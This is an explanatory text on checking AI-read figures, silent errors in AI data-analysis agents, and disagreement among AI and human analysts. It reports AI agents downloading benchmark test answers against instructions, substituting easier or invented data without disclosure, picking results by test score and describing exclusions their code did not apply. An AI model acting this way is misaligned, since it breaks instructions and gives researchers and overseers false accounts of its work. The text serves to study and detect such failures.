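The wording of the request had some effect. When Oamen and colleagues asked for a general description instead of asking about the blurred item, GPT-5.2 mentioned the problem more often, in 23% of cases. Gemini 3.1 Pro mentioned it less often, dropping from 71% to 59%.

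The same team also asked questions with false premises. Some mentioned a line that was not in the chart, and others quoted a value 20% to 30% away from the real one. Answers were scored from 0 for accepting the premise to 1 for rejecting it, and the average also included questions that the figure could not answer. Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 0.91, GPT-5.2 0.81 and Phi-4 Multimodal 0.21. A researcher who wants an independent reading is therefore better off not mentioning the value she expects.

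### Checking a value that came from an image

The most direct check is to redraw the figure. The assistant plots the values it extracted on the same axes, and the researcher lays the new plot over the original. Misplaced points, missing curves and invented data show up immediately. The check fails if the assistant makes the same mistake when reading and redrawing the figure. Suppose it takes the logarithmic axis for a linear one and reads the point at pixel 300 as 50.5 instead of 10. If it redraws 50.5 on a linear axis, the point lands on pixel 300 again and the two plots match. The assistant should therefore redraw the ticks as well, because the tick for 10 would land at pixel 382 instead of pixel 300, where it is printed. An overlay also won't reveal that two curves have swapped names if both are in the right place.

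Digitising software such as WebPlotDigitizer makes the axis calculation visible, because a person usually marks the ticks and the software converts positions into values. Carstensen cites a study of figures from randomised trials in which two people's readings agreed with the trial authors' data 75% and 73% of the time with digitising software, and 66% and 69% without it.

A researcher can also ask the assistant which panel, curve and conditions it read the value from, and which two ticks it used. This helps catch cases where the assistant correctly read the wrong data. In one CrossPanel question about the shapes of human and mouse samples, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B read the human bars correctly, but the question was about the mouse. Its explanation included the word "human", so a reader could have caught the mistake. Knowing the location doesn't help when the model looks in the right place but misreads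 the value. The same model once identified the right material but reported a change at 150–200 °C that the figure showed at 200–230 °C. Misreadings at the stated location were the most common of the four kinds of error for all 15 models, and they affected between 19% and 67% of all answers.

Telling the assistant at the start where to look works better. Lu and colleagues told Qwen3.5-35B-A3B which object and conditions to look at, without revealing the value, and the number of correct readings rose from 29 to 42 out of 57. Supplying separate images of the figure's four quarters instead raised it only to 30. The smaller Qwen3.5-4B did best with both kinds of help, improving from 25 to 36. With only 57 questions, the estimates of these gains are imprecise, but naming the curve has no downside for a researcher who already knows which one she needs.

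Repeated readings remove some random errors. Berkane and colleagues had a model read each chart up to 20 times and took the median for every cell of the table. This raised the score of Seed 1.6 Flash from 35.1 to 43.2 and that of Qwen3-VL from 52.9 to 56.2, but TinyChart, a specialised model, gained less than one point. The median of 9.8, 10, 10, 11 and 50.5 is 10, so a single reading on the wrong scale doesn't distort the result. But if the model wrongly treats the axis as linear in three readings out of five, the median will be wrong too.

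Disagreement between readings can still be a warning. Tables with more disagreement tended to have lower scores, but the correlation was only between −0.30 and −0.37, and a model that makes the same mistake every time will look reliable. Repetition also made the process 4 to 16 times as expensive, and none of the repeated readings came close to the 87.8 that Gemini 2.5 Pro scored with a single reading, so using a better model seems more worthwhile than combining many readings by a weak one. There is even less evidence for asking the model how confident it is. PlotPick shows the model's own confidence score, but Carstensen has not tested whether that score helps identify incorrect values.

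The best check is to obtain the source data from a repository or the authors. The researcher should then redraw the published figure from the data before relying on it, because the file may hold a different version of the results, as the faulty ChartX tables did. The file might also contain individual measurements where the figure shows averages, or raw values where it shows logarithms.

If the data are not available, she can at least include the uncertainty in her analysis. If she can place the point at pixel 300 to within two pixels, its value on the logarithmic axis is between 9.5 and 10.5. She can run the analysis with both limits and see whether the conclusion changes.

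### Figures that the assistant draws

When an assistant draws a figure, the researcher usually has the dataset and the code, so nobody needs to estimate values from pixels. But the figure can still misrepresent the data, even if the statistics in the report are correct.

In the drug experiment with six dishes of cells, for example, the logarithmic expression values ran from 4.80 in the lowest untreated dish to 7.47 in the highest treated one. If the assistant's code draws one point per dish and sets the vertical axis to run from 5 to 7, those two dishes fall outside the frame and disappear, usually without a warning. The four remaining points make the results look much more consistent than they are. Code can also plot data from an outdated file, or sort the group names without sorting their values.

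Counting the points in the figure would show that two dishes are missing. For larger datasets, the assistant can save the exact numbers it passes to the plotting command, along with the axis limits, and the researcher can compare them with the results table. She can also redraw the figure from the original file using code someone else wrote. Some systems, such as OmniScientist, inspect their own plots. A model that inspects the finished image may detect overlapping labels or an empty panel, but it can't detect that two dishes are missing unless it is also given the expected number.

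The choice of axis can exaggerate or conceal a difference. If the assistant draws the two group averages, 5.60 and 6.67, as bars on an axis that starts at 5, the treated bar is 2.8 times as tall as the untreated one. If the axis starts at 0, it is 1.19 times as tall. Neither matches the actual ratio of 2.1, because the averages are logarithms. Starting the axis at 0 makes sense for bars of ordinary quantities, but on a logarithmic scale the zero point depends on the unit of measurement. The assistant could convert the averages back to ordinary units, or draw points instead of bars and state the scale on the axis.

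Error bars are meaningless without a definition. For each group in this experiment, the assistant could draw any of the following:

| What the error bar shows | Length on each side of the average |
|---|---|
| Standard deviation of the three dishes | 0.80 |
| Standard error (0.80/√3) | 0.46 |
| 95% confidence interval (4.30 times the standard error) | 1.99 |
| Standard error if the code wrongly counts 12 independent samples | about 0.23 |

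If the error bars show the standard error of 0.46, the untreated bar ends at 6.06 and the treated bar begins at 6.21. Many readers would take that gap to mean a significant difference, although the p-value for these six dishes is 0.18. If the bars show confidence intervals instead, they overlap over most of their length. The caption therefore has to specify what the bars show and how many independent results they are based on. A researcher can then recalculate one bar from the data. Here, that check would also expose the earlier counting mistake, because the drawn bar would be about half as long as it should be.

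The figure, the caption and the text can also contradict each other. An assistant may correct its analysis and regenerate the figure but leave the old caption, or it may describe a difference of 1.07 on the logarithmic scale as an increase of 7%. The simplest precaution is to have the code write every number to one results file and fill in the figure, the caption and the text from that file. This prevents contradictions, but any error in the file will appear in all three.

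### Do AI systems notice the contradictions?

Two benchmarks from 2025 tested AI models on mistakes that people had found in real papers. SPOT collected errors serious enough for a correction or a retraction, including some in figures, and the best model found only about a fifth of all the errors. PRISMM-Bench collected contradictions between text, figures, tables and equations that peer reviewers had pointed out, and the best model answered a little over half of its multiple-choice questions correctly. Newer models have since replaced the ones tested.

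In 2026, Oamen and colleagues rewrote the captions of 100 figures so that each contained two or three plausible but false claims, then asked models to describe the figures. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro followed the image instead of the caption for 89% of the false claims. Llama 4 Maverick did so for 74%, the largest Qwen3-VL model for 54%, and Phi-4 Multimodal for 5%. This test is easier than proofreading, because a model could pass by describing the figure correctly without telling the reader that the caption was wrong.

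Cao and colleagues tested whether models can detect a mismatch within the figure itself, between measured points and the curve fitted to them. Given a calibration plot, the model had to say whether the fit was reliable, unreliable or absent. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 84.4, and a model the team had trained for such plots scored 90.5. GPT-5.4 scored only 54.7, although it had the highest score for describing the plots. A researcher who chose a model by its descriptions would therefore have picked a much poorer judge of fit than Gemini 3.1 Pro.

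In these two tests, the model is given the contradiction in the image or in the caption. Neither test covers truncated axes, undefined error bars or plots that leave out some of their data. A model could learn to spot the first two from the image and caption, but it would also need the dataset to find missing data.

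## How can a data analysis be wrong when nothing fails?

A silent error gives a plausible result and no error message, so nothing prompts the agent or the researcher to look for it. A loud error, such as failing to find a file or trying to add a word to a number, stops the program with a message. The agent can then read the message, change the code and try again. *An Extensible Agentic Framework for Expert-Level Automation of Atomistic Simulations* (2026) compares the two kinds in computer simulations of materials, using human experts to classify the errors. On a task about the movement of lithium ions, all five runs of the basic agent contained silent errors. On a task about depositing copper, runs with strong language models had no silent errors and two loud ones, which the agent had a chance to repair.

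### Misread columns and missing values

A column called "date" may hold the date of a visit or of a diagnosis, and one called "weight" may be in kilograms or pounds, but the code runs either way. *Trace Integrity for LLM Data Agents* (2026) gives the example of an agent that selects patients by visit date when the question was about diagnosis date. *Are LLMs Ready for Scientific Discovery?* (2026) lists choosing the wrong variable as one of five recurring errors in models' analyses of scientific data. Stronger models chose the wrong variable less often, and more of their remaining errors came from using a wrong method or misjudging how two variables were related.

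Missing values cause trouble because many datasets record them as numbers. Suppose a file holds the systolic blood pressure of 100 patients. Ninety-nine readings are 120, and one is missing, which the clinic entered as −999. If the code treats −999 as a measurement, the mean is

(99 × 120 − 999) / 100 = 108.8

A blood pressure of 108.8 is normal, so a reader would have no reason to question it. If a second group of 100 patients all had readings of 120, with none missing, the report would show a difference of 11.2 between two groups with identical measurements. Five missing values would have lowered the mean to 64, which any doctor would query, so a rare missing-value code is more likely to go unnoticed than a common one. With one missing value, the median is still 120, but the standard deviation is 112, several times that of a real group of patients.

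In other fields, the data need a correction that the file does not apply. Climate data often come on a grid of latitudes and longitudes, where a cell at 60° north covers half the area of a cell at the equator. A plain average counts both cells equally and gives the polar regions too much weight. *From FAIR to AWARE* (Kuznetsov, Pantiukhin and colleagues, 2026) describes a test by Zhou and colleagues in which an agent calculated the water balance of large river basins. The agent did not weight each cell by the share of it that is land, although it had a description of the data and its script had located the variable for cell area. The resulting figure looked polished, and its values were within a few per cent of the correct ones.

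### Joins, filters and lost rows

A join combines two tables by matching a key, such as a patient number. Suppose one table lists one outcome for each of 40 patients, 20 treated and 20 untreated, and a second table lists four clinic visits per patient. The join returns one row for every match, so the result has 160 rows, and each patient's outcome appears four times.

The group averages stay the same, and so does the spread of the values, apart from a tiny correction. But the standard error, which measures the uncertainty of an average, is the standard deviation s divided by the square root of the number of rows:

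s/√(4n) = ½ × s/√n

The standard error is therefore about half as large as it should be. The t-value is the difference between the groups divided by its standard error, so t = 1.2 becomes t = 2.4, and the p-value falls from 0.24 to about 0.02. The mistake has the same effect as counting samples instead of dishes in the experiment on gene X.

Real joins are usually messier. If some patients have ten visits and others have one, the averages change too, because patients with more visits count more. Patients may also drop out of the result if they have no visits, or if their number is "007" in one table and 7 in the other.

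Queries can also be wrong without failing. *Trace Integrity for LLM Data Agents* describes queries that group the data by the wrong key or leave out a required exclusion. In one of its examples, the agent says it excluded trial accounts, but the query it ran includes them. A researcher who checked only the agent's explanation would miss the error.

Many statistical functions automatically exclude any row that is missing a value for a variable in the model. With ten variables, each missing independently in 5% of rows, only about 60% of the rows (0.95¹⁰) remain. If the sickest patients missed the most tests, the result describes a healthier group than the full dataset, and the report may still give the original number of patients.

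### Data that did not come from the file

An agent that can't open a file may write a small dataset of made-up patients to test its code, and then never replace it with the real data. The code runs without errors and produces a figure based on the made-up patients.

*OmicsBench* (Shaked and Nagisetty, 2026) recorded how agents failed on analyses of real biological data, using a language model to label the failures. Synthetic or placeholder output accounted for 20% of the labels given to Grok 4.3 and at most 7% of those for any other system. Agents also wrote answers from memory without using the data, which accounted for half of the Grok 4.3 failures that could be grouped by type but no more than 7% for the others. Such answers can look convincing because the tasks are based on published papers.

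Substitute data can be real and still be wrong for the purpose. Kuznetsov and colleagues collected 28 incidents from four agent systems that their group runs. In one, an agent lost access to a high-resolution version of a climate model and used a different one. The log recorded the swap correctly, but the average was now taken over a different set of models. In another, an agent was estimating future warming. It took a model's future temperatures and subtracted a reanalysis, a reconstruction of past weather from observations and a model. If the climate model runs 1.5 °C too warm and predicts 2 °C of warming, this calculation gives 3.5 °C. The agent should have subtracted the same model's simulation of the past, which would have cancelled the bias. Both datasets were correct, and only a review caught the mistake.

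### The same mistakes, run after run

*Performance, Failures, and Oversight of a Large Language Model Agent* (2026), a study from University College London and Moorfields Eye Hospital, shows how often such errors repeat. The researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the public data from a completed study of 7,802 eyes with a disease that damages central vision. They withheld the original code and results, which they kept for comparison. The agent worked in three modes, from a chat window to the largely independent Cowork. In nine of the 27 runs, it only proposed research questions. In another nine, it wrote and carried out its own analysis plan, and in the remaining nine it followed a plan from the researchers. Of the 18 runs that involved an analysis, one failed completely.

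The main errors concerned how long it took an eye to reach 70 letters on a reading chart:

| Error | Where it occurred | Agent's value | Reference value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A strict inequality that left out eyes exactly on the boundary | 7 of 9 runs with the agent's own plan | 5,794 eyes | 5,978 eyes |
| Effect of initial vision given per letter instead of per five letters | 5 of the same 9 runs | hazard ratio 1.075 | 1.434 |
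| Number of injections included in the model, although the plan excluded it | Runs with the researchers' plan | hazard ratio 1.22 to 1.44 | 1.434 |
| Follow-up time split into too many intervals | 1 run with the researchers' plan | 83,088 rows | 35,949 rows |

The hazard ratio compares how quickly eyes reach the target. In the reference analysis, eyes that started five letters better reached it at 1.434 times the rate. The agent's 1.075 is nearly the same result expressed per letter, since 1.075⁵ = 1.436, but a doctor who read it as per five letters would greatly underestimate the effect. The injections affected the results of only some runs. Of the eight completed runs with the researchers' plan, four gave hazard ratios 12% to 15% too low and four were close to the reference.

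All six runs in the Chat and Code modes made the same boundary error and produced results that agreed, so repeating the analysis would not have exposed the missing 184 eyes. The headline number, the median time to reach 70 letters, would not have exposed them either, because it was 2.03 or 2.04 years with or without those eyes. A good plan also did not guarantee good code, since one of the two best plans explicitly excluded the injection count from the model but the agent's own code included it.

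The run with too many rows also got the direction of another effect wrong. It reported that eyes with better initial vision kept good vision for a shorter time, and described this as paradoxical rather than as a possible mistake. The faulty model looked better than the correct one because its concordance, a measure of how well a model ranks the eyes, was 0.867 instead of 0.749. The written summaries were fully satisfactory in 8 of 17 cases, had minor problems in 7 and contained clinically important errors in 2.

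None of the original runs tested the assumptions of the statistical model. When the researchers later asked for such tests, the agent did them in 17 of 18 runs. The tests showed that the reference analysis violated one of the assumptions, and the researchers noted that it had not allowed for results from the same patient being related. The agent had made the same omission, so an analysis could match the reference and still be wrong. The study covers one AI model and one dataset that people had already cleaned, which left little room for errors like the −999.

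### When the answer reaches the analysis

Data leakage occurs when information from the test data, or from the answer itself, reaches the analysis being tested. An ordinary coding mistake can cause it. Suppose the agent trains a model on the table of 160 rows to predict patients' outcomes, and sets aside a random fifth of the rows as a test. Each patient has four rows, so the chance that a test row has no copy in the training data is only about 0.2³, or 0.8%. The model can therefore score well by matching test rows to patients in its training data. Another common form of leakage is choosing the most promising genes from the whole dataset before setting the test rows aside.

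Agents with internet access can also find the answers online. *DiscoveryAgent* (Queen, Ciucă and colleagues, 2026) reports two such incidents from one comparison. Several AI systems had to build models that predict how mutations change a protein's function, using ProteinGym, a public collection of laboratory measurements. While working on this, Kosmos retrieved labels and scores for the benchmark from the internet. Queen and colleagues left Kosmos out of the comparison, so it can't show how well Kosmos would have done without them.

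The second incident involved their own system, DiscoveryAgent. During an autonomous run, it downloaded test data against its instructions and later used predictions that came from the download. An AI auditor traced the problem to a particular round. The team restored a saved state from the end of round 5, blocked specific web addresses, isolated the system's files and repeated the research from round 6. They then checked that the final model was free of the leaked data. This model ranked third of 113 methods, behind one existing method and a version of DiscoveryAgent steered by a scientist.

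Neither download produced an error message. A leaked answer usually just makes a model look better, and an agent working towards a high score has no reason to treat that as a problem.

### Four ways to get a flattering result

Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, tested two systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, for four failures: choosing favourable benchmarks, data leakage, misused metrics and selection after the fact. They invented a task that no model could have seen in training. The systems had to develop a method for sorting strings of coloured shapes into "accept" and "reject" according to a hidden rule.

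In the test for the first failure, the systems had to pick four of 20 datasets. When The AI Scientist v2 could see the best previous score for each dataset, 47.1% of its choices came from the easiest of five difficulty levels, compared with 18.0% when the scores were hidden. Agent Laboratory took the first four datasets on the list, whatever their order, in 82.4% of the runs in which it made a choice.

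To test for leakage, Luo and colleagues secretly flipped 20% or 30% of the labels in the test data. Even a method that had learned the hidden rule perfectly would then score only about 80% or 70%, so a clearly higher score would suggest that the system had seen the test labels. The AI Scientist v2 exceeded this limit in five of 20 runs, scoring 100% in three of them. But neither it nor Agent Laboratory had trained on the test labels. In those five runs, The AI Scientist v2 had replaced the data with easier data of its own or used only part of the file, and its papers did not always mention this. Agent Laboratory also made up a dataset in one run, to save time, and did not disclose it. The score in that run stayed below the limit, so the test would not have detected the made-up data.

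Luo and colleagues found no deliberate misuse of metrics either. Mo's account of the study, which includes leakage and misused metrics among the systems' failures, therefore goes further than the results. Luo and colleagues did find that the order in which the instructions listed two equally suitable metrics affected which ones Agent Laboratory reported. The AI Scientist v2 sometimes replaced both with a metric of its own.

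The evidence for selection after the fact was much stronger. The AI Scientist v2 and Agent Laboratory both try several experiments and choose one to develop or report. Luo and colleagues took sets of five experiments and reversed the test scores, so that the experiment with the worst training and validation results had the best test score. The AI Scientist v2 chose that experiment in 49% of trials, up from none before the reversal. For Agent Laboratory, the share rose from 1% to 10%.

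Choosing the method with the highest test score inflates the result, even if every experiment is run honestly. Suppose an agent tries 20 methods that are each correct 70% of the time, and tests each on 1,000 cases. If their errors are independent, the best of the 20 will score about 72.7% on average, purely by luck. A paper that mentions only that method will report an improvement that does not exist.

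These failures are hard to detect from a finished paper alone. For each failure, Luo and colleagues asked a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to judge 200 projects, half of which had that failure. Given only the paper, the model was right 51.4% of the time, no better than chance. Given the logs and code as well, it was right 74.0% of the time. Accuracy improved most for leakage, from 45.5% to 80.0%, but the team had inserted the leakage by hand and edited the logs to match, and naturally occurring leakage may be harder to spot. The model also wrongly flagged 30% of the sound projects. If only one project in ten had a fault, fewer than a quarter of the projects it flagged would be faulty.

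### Scores on realistic analyses

Benchmarks of data analysis in biology show that agents now answer most short questions correctly but still struggle with whole studies. Three of them, with scores from 2026, are:

| Benchmark | Material | Best or typical score in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| BixBench | 205 questions about existing analyses | 70% to 73% for several general agents |
| BixBench3 | 20 published studies, with 138 results to reproduce | 0.48 (GPT-5.6 Sol) |
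| OmicsBench | 97 analyses with 662 steps | 0.57 without feedback, 0.67 with feedback (Claude Opus 5) |

The *Bioinfoysis Technical Report* (2026) collects the BixBench scores, which the agents' own developers reported. *BixBench3* (Koch, Wassie and colleagues, 2026) gave 13 models the raw data of each study, its research question and the methods to use. A result passed if it was close enough to the published one to keep its main biological meaning, a threshold the team set with experts' help. An average attempt took 6.8 hours and cost $43. Neither of the two larger tests included the newest models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5.

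Low scores can have causes other than silent errors. Claude Opus 5 scored 0.41 on BixBench3 partly because it put some results in the wrong format, and many of the worst attempts stopped early or kept retrying a failed step. *BIABench* (2026), a benchmark for biological images, notes that BixBench3 ran each task only once and with one type of agent software. Koch and colleagues work for Edison Scientific, the company behind Kosmos.

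OmicsBench gives a better idea of how agents go wrong when they do deliver an answer. For every system, the most common failure was submitting far too many or far too few results. A typical cause was that the agent applied its own rule instead of the one it had been given. For example, it might return a fixed number of top genes for every group, or test only the genes on a list it had written itself instead of the whole dataset. The result is still a list of genes, so the mistake is easy to miss. A language model classified the failures, though, and Shaked and Nagisetty did not compare its labels with human judgements.

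Agents also scored lower on later steps, particularly those that relied on earlier answers. Telling agents that an answer was wrong and letting them try again raised scores by 0.09 to 0.13. Shaked and Nagisetty call this an upper limit on the real benefit, because an agent can also pass by guessing or by loosening a threshold until its answer is accepted.

BixBench3 and OmicsBench both specify much of the method, so readers can learn little from their scores about whether an agent can choose a suitable analysis, or about cases where several sound analyses give different results.

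### Making silent errors loud

The simplest remedy is an assertion, a line of code that stops the program if a condition is false. An assertion that every blood pressure lies between 40 and 300 would stop at −999. An assertion that the table still has 40 rows after the join would stop at 160. Each check has gaps, which is why an analysis needs more than one:

| Check | What it catches | What it can miss |
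|---|---|---|
| Counts of rows and of different patients after every step | Repeated or lost rows, unexpected exclusions | Wrong values in the right number of rows |
| Range assertions | Impossible values, many unit errors | A code that looks like a real value, such as 99 for an unknown age |
| Data dictionary | Misread columns, units and missing-value codes | Code that ignores the dictionary |
| Shuffled labels | Repeated rows, some forms of leakage | Wrong units, answers downloaded from elsewhere |
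| Planted effect | Wrong column, scale or direction | Repeated rows, missing-value codes |
| Negative control | Bias between groups, a method that finds effects everywhere | Errors that affect only the real outcome |
| Test data out of reach | Downloaded answers, selection by test score | Answers that the model learned in training |

It helps to count distinct patients as well as rows, because if a join loses ten patients and repeats ten others, the table still has 40 rows. In the eye study, counts could have exposed both the 83,088 rows and the missing eyes, but only because the researchers knew what numbers to expect. For a new dataset, the agent can print how many rows each filter removes, so that someone can ask why 184 eyes disappeared at one step.

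A data dictionary lists each column's meaning, unit, permitted values and code for missing values. The agent in the eye study had a data dictionary and still made its mistakes, so the analysis code needs to include the dictionary's rules. Kuznetsov and colleagues want datasets to come with machine-readable rules and tested instructions for loading the data. In the evaluation by Zhou and colleagues, restricting the models to validated tools raised the share of tasks solved at the first attempt from about 5% to 82%, but this was a single study with seven hydrology tasks.

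*Fail Loudly* (2026) describes RADAR, software that records what an agent has learned about its files and checks each operation against that record. Silent errors had persisted in an agent that repeatedly reviewed its own work. In tests, both the record and the automatic checks helped reduce these errors.

Shuffling the labels tests the whole analysis on data in which the treatment has no effect. The researcher randomly reassigns the labels "treated" and "untreated" among the 40 patients and reruns everything from the original files, perhaps 1,000 times. About 5% of these runs should give a p-value below 0.05 if the analysis is sound. With the faulty join, about 34% would. She has to shuffle the patients' labels before the join, because shuffling the 160 rows afterwards would separate the copies and hide the mistake. The same test can reveal leakage if a model still predicts shuffled outcomes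 better than chance. It would not have revealed the ProteinGym downloads, because the downloaded labels would not match the shuffled ones and the score would fall, just as it would in a sound analysis.

To plant an effect, the researcher changes a copy of the data by a known amount and checks whether the analysis finds the change. In the drug experiment, adding 1 to every treated value on the logarithmic scale should double the reported ratio, from 2.1 to 4.2. If the code wrongly divided the two averages, the result would go from 1.19 to 1.37, revealing the error even if she didn't know the true ratio. The check would also show whether the code had reversed the direction of the effect. But it would miss the −999 in the blood pressure file, because adding 10 to every value, including the −999, raises the mean by exactly 10, as expected.

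A negative control is an outcome or dataset in which there should be nothing to find. A drug can't change blood pressure measured before treatment began, so an apparent effect there suggests that the groups already differed or that the code mixed them up. In *OpenScientist*, Roberts, Abrams and colleagues (2026) used a randomised control when testing their assistant on data from patients with multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. They report that the assistant distinguished real signals from the randomised data, and that some of its hypotheses held up in a separate group of patients. This was one case study by the system's developers, so it can't show how often the assistant would report an effect that isn't there.

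An instruction isn't enough to protect the test data, as the DiscoveryAgent download showed. Shaked and Nagisetty ran every OmicsBench analysis without network access and kept 94 of the 97 tasks private. A researcher can also store the test labels on another computer and score only the final model, once, which prevents the agent from choosing among its experiments by their test scores. These precautions don't help if the model saw the answers in training. When asked about the eye study without any files, Claude could recall the published number of eyes, 5,978, although seven of its 17 completed analyses gave 5,794. For published results, a test with new measurements is safer.

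## Which result should be believed when sound analyses of the same data disagree?

A wrong unit or a repeated row is a mistake that a researcher can correct once she finds it, but some choices in an analysis have several defensible answers. Suppose an analyst wants to know whether football referees give more red cards to players with dark skin. She has to decide what to do with players whose skin tone nobody rated, whether to treat skin tone as a scale or as two groups, where to put players with intermediate skin tones, which other differences between players to adjust for, and how to calculate the standard error.

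A specification is one complete set of analysis choices. If an analysis involves five choices with three defensible options each, there are 3⁵ = 243 specifications. Two more three-option choices bring the total to 2,187. A report usually presents one or a few of them.

### Human teams disagree too

In *Many Analysts, One Data Set*, Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues (2018) gave 29 teams the red-card question and the same data. The teams reported odds ratios from 0.89 to 2.93, with a median of 1.31. A value above 1 means that dark-skinned players had higher odds of a red card. Twenty teams found a statistically significant effect and nine did not. The 29 teams adjusted for 21 different combinations of variables.

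In *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis*, Breznau, Rinke and colleagues (2022) asked 73 teams to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policies. The teams disagreed even about the direction of the effect.

Critics doubt that such results discredit social science. Auspurg and Brüderl (2021), in *Has the Credibility of the Social Sciences Been Credibly Destroyed?*, reanalysed the red-card data to examine whether they do. Engzell (2023), in *A universe of uncertainty hiding in plain sight*, objects that the immigration study tested several hypotheses, because teams could choose between two measures of immigration and six kinds of policy, from pensions to housing. Immigration could plausibly affect support for unemployment benefits but not for pensions. Breznau and Rinke (2023), in *Reply to Engzell*, reply that they wanted to reproduce a common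 situation in which researchers have a hypothesis and data that seem suitable for testing it. Both points can be right, since much of the disagreement may come from a vague question, and both researchers and users of AI assistants often start with one.

### Nearly 5,000 AI analysts

Studies with dozens of human teams take months or years. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) replaced the teams with AI agents and ran 4,946 analyses of three datasets. The first was the red-card data. The second came from a randomised trial by METR, a research organisation, and was used to test whether AI assistance makes programming tasks take longer. The third was an American election survey, used to test whether people who watch more television news hold policy views closer to their stated ideology.

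Bertran and colleagues also told each agent exactly which quantity to estimate and gave it one of five personas, which are instructions about the attitude to take. The agents ran on four models from 2025: Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and two versions of Qwen3. A separate AI auditor then read the full transcript of each run and rejected runs with serious faults, such as invented results or estimates of the wrong quantity.

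| Persona | Instruction to the agent | Runs rejected by the auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Negative | Expect the hypothesis to be false | 21% |
| Standard | None beyond a rigorous analysis | 23% |
| Positive | Expect the hypothesis to be true | 22% |
| Confirmation-seeking | Search widely and present the most supportive defensible specification | 53% |
| Strong confirmation-seeking | The same, with maximum support as the overriding goal | 57% |

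The persona had a large effect on the conclusions. The share of runs in which the agent declared the hypothesis supported was higher under the strong confirmation-seeking persona than under the negative one, by 34 percentage points for television news and 66 points for programming. Most of this difference came from the instruction to search for confirmation. Without it, agents whose persona expected the hypothesis to be true reached only modestly different conclusions from agents whose persona expected it to be false. The choice of model also affected the conclusions, especially for the red-card and programming data.

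The auditor passed 3,303 runs, or 67%. It rejected confirmation-seeking runs more than twice as often as the others, which narrowed the gap between personas but didn't close it. An audit of this kind can't close the gap, because it checks whether each analysis is valid, and two valid analyses can disagree. The auditor was itself a Claude model, so it may also have missed some of the same problems the agents missed.

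In this experiment, the auditor could see a search within a run. But if a researcher starts 20 separate runs with a neutral prompt and keeps the one she likes best, an auditor who receives only that run's transcript cannot tell that the other 19 exist.

### A stated belief can be enough

In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) gave each agent a prompt that included a short paragraph stating a belief, for example that immigration weakens support for the welfare state, or that it strengthens it. The prompt told the agent to analyse the data rigorously and did not ask it to find support for any view. Other agents worked on coffee and health, social media and teenagers' mental health, and gut bacteria and body weight. Each agent fitted ten specifications in each of ten rounds, then chose one of the 100 for its report.

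An AI reviewer found no major error in 137 of the 160 reports (86%). Reviewers with doctoral-level training in statistics or related fields assessed summaries of 40 analyses, three reviewers to each, and a majority passed 31 (78%). The reviewers often disagreed with one another, so it was uncertain which analyses were sound.

Among the reports that passed the AI reviewer, the effects estimated by agents with opposing beliefs about immigration differed by 0.020 on average. Estimates from human researchers with opposing views had differed by 0.028 on the same data. When Miao and colleagues shuffled the data so that immigration had no relationship with welfare attitudes, the agents' estimates still differed by 0.008.

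According to the logs, the two groups had nearly identical results in the first round. The gap grew as the agents decided what to try next, and again when they picked a result to report. In one case, two agents got almost the same negative estimate from a simple model. The anti-immigration agent took it as evidence for its belief, while the pro-immigration agent attributed it to other differences between countries and moved on to models that compare each country with itself over time. A statistician could defend either response, but each agent accepted or questioned the estimate according to its assigned belief.

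Beliefs alone had much less effect in the experiment by Bertran and colleagues. The difference probably arose because Miao and colleagues required every agent to fit 100 specifications and choose among them. Bertran and colleagues also gave their agents an exact quantity to estimate, but that does not seem to explain the difference, because similar gaps appeared when Miao and colleagues did the same. When a researcher tells an assistant what she expects and then asks it to "try a few more models", the situation is closer to the experiment by Miao and colleagues.

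### Which choices cause the disagreement?

In *When AI Analysts Disagree*, Gao and Xiao (2026) gave 150 Claude agents ten years of trading data for a large American stock fund. The agents tested six hypotheses, each about the yearly change in a feature of the market. The spread in this table is the range of the middle half of the estimates.

| Feature | Spread, in % per year | Most influential choice | Share of variance it explains |
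|---|---|---|---|
| Trading volume | 10.69 | Count dollars or shares | 95% |
| Quoted spread | 0.43 | Use logarithms or plain values | 88% |
| Price impact | 10.34 | Type of measure | 62% |
| Volatility | 0.54 | Use logarithms or plain values | 21% |
| Market efficiency | 2.43 | Use absolute or signed values | 17% |
| Realised spread | 5.28 | How to weight the trades | 14% |

Estimates of the trend in trading volume differed almost entirely because some agents measured volume in dollars and others in shares. Those that used dollars typically found a rise of 6.1% per year, and those that used shares found a fall of 4.6%. These results can both be true, because dollar volume is the number of shares traded multiplied by their price. If the price rises by about 11% per year while the number of shares traded falls by 4.6%, dollar volume grows by about 6%. The reader therefore only has to decide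 whether she wants to know about dollars or shares.

Disagreement about market efficiency is harder to resolve. One common measure is the autocorrelation of price changes, which indicates how well one change predicts the next. Agents that used its absolute value typically found a rise of 1.6% per year, while those that kept the sign found a fall of 0.6%. No single choice accounted for most of the disagreement, so settling one would leave much of it in place.

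Researchers can only examine the choices they know about. For the red-card analyses, Bertran and colleagues sorted the agents' decisions into a fixed list of categories, and a third of the 1,120 decisions fitted none of them. *ForkSCOPE* (Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng, 2026) instead built a list from the code of 204 of those AI analyses and 19 by human teams. Language models extracted each decision, grouped equivalent ones and treated two options as alternatives if one analysis could not sensibly use both. The resulting list had 317 choices with 777 options. Of the choices that came up most often, 60% had no counterpart in the earlier list.

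Only 17 of the 317 choices were both common and seriously contested. The method for calculating standard errors had the strongest association with whether the hypothesis was declared supported. Nobody assigned the choices at random, so this association may not be causal. The total of 317 is approximate, because repeated runs on identical input gave totals between about 281 and 317.

The reports left out some of these choices. From the text alone, Balaji and colleagues could recover about 64% of the decisions in the AI agents' code and 53% of those in the human teams' code. Unlisted choices might also explain some of the variation in the immigration study, where, as they note, the differences that the organisers had identified left 95.2% of it unexplained.

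### Twenty tests and one report

Selective reporting means running several analyses and publishing the one with the preferred result. Suppose a drug has no effect and a researcher tests it in 20 independent ways, each with a 5% chance of a false positive. The chance that all 20 tests correctly find nothing is 0.95²⁰, or 36%, so the chance of at least one significant result is

1 − 0.95²⁰ = 0.64

If she publishes only that result, readers will assume a false-positive rate of 5% when the real rate was 64%.

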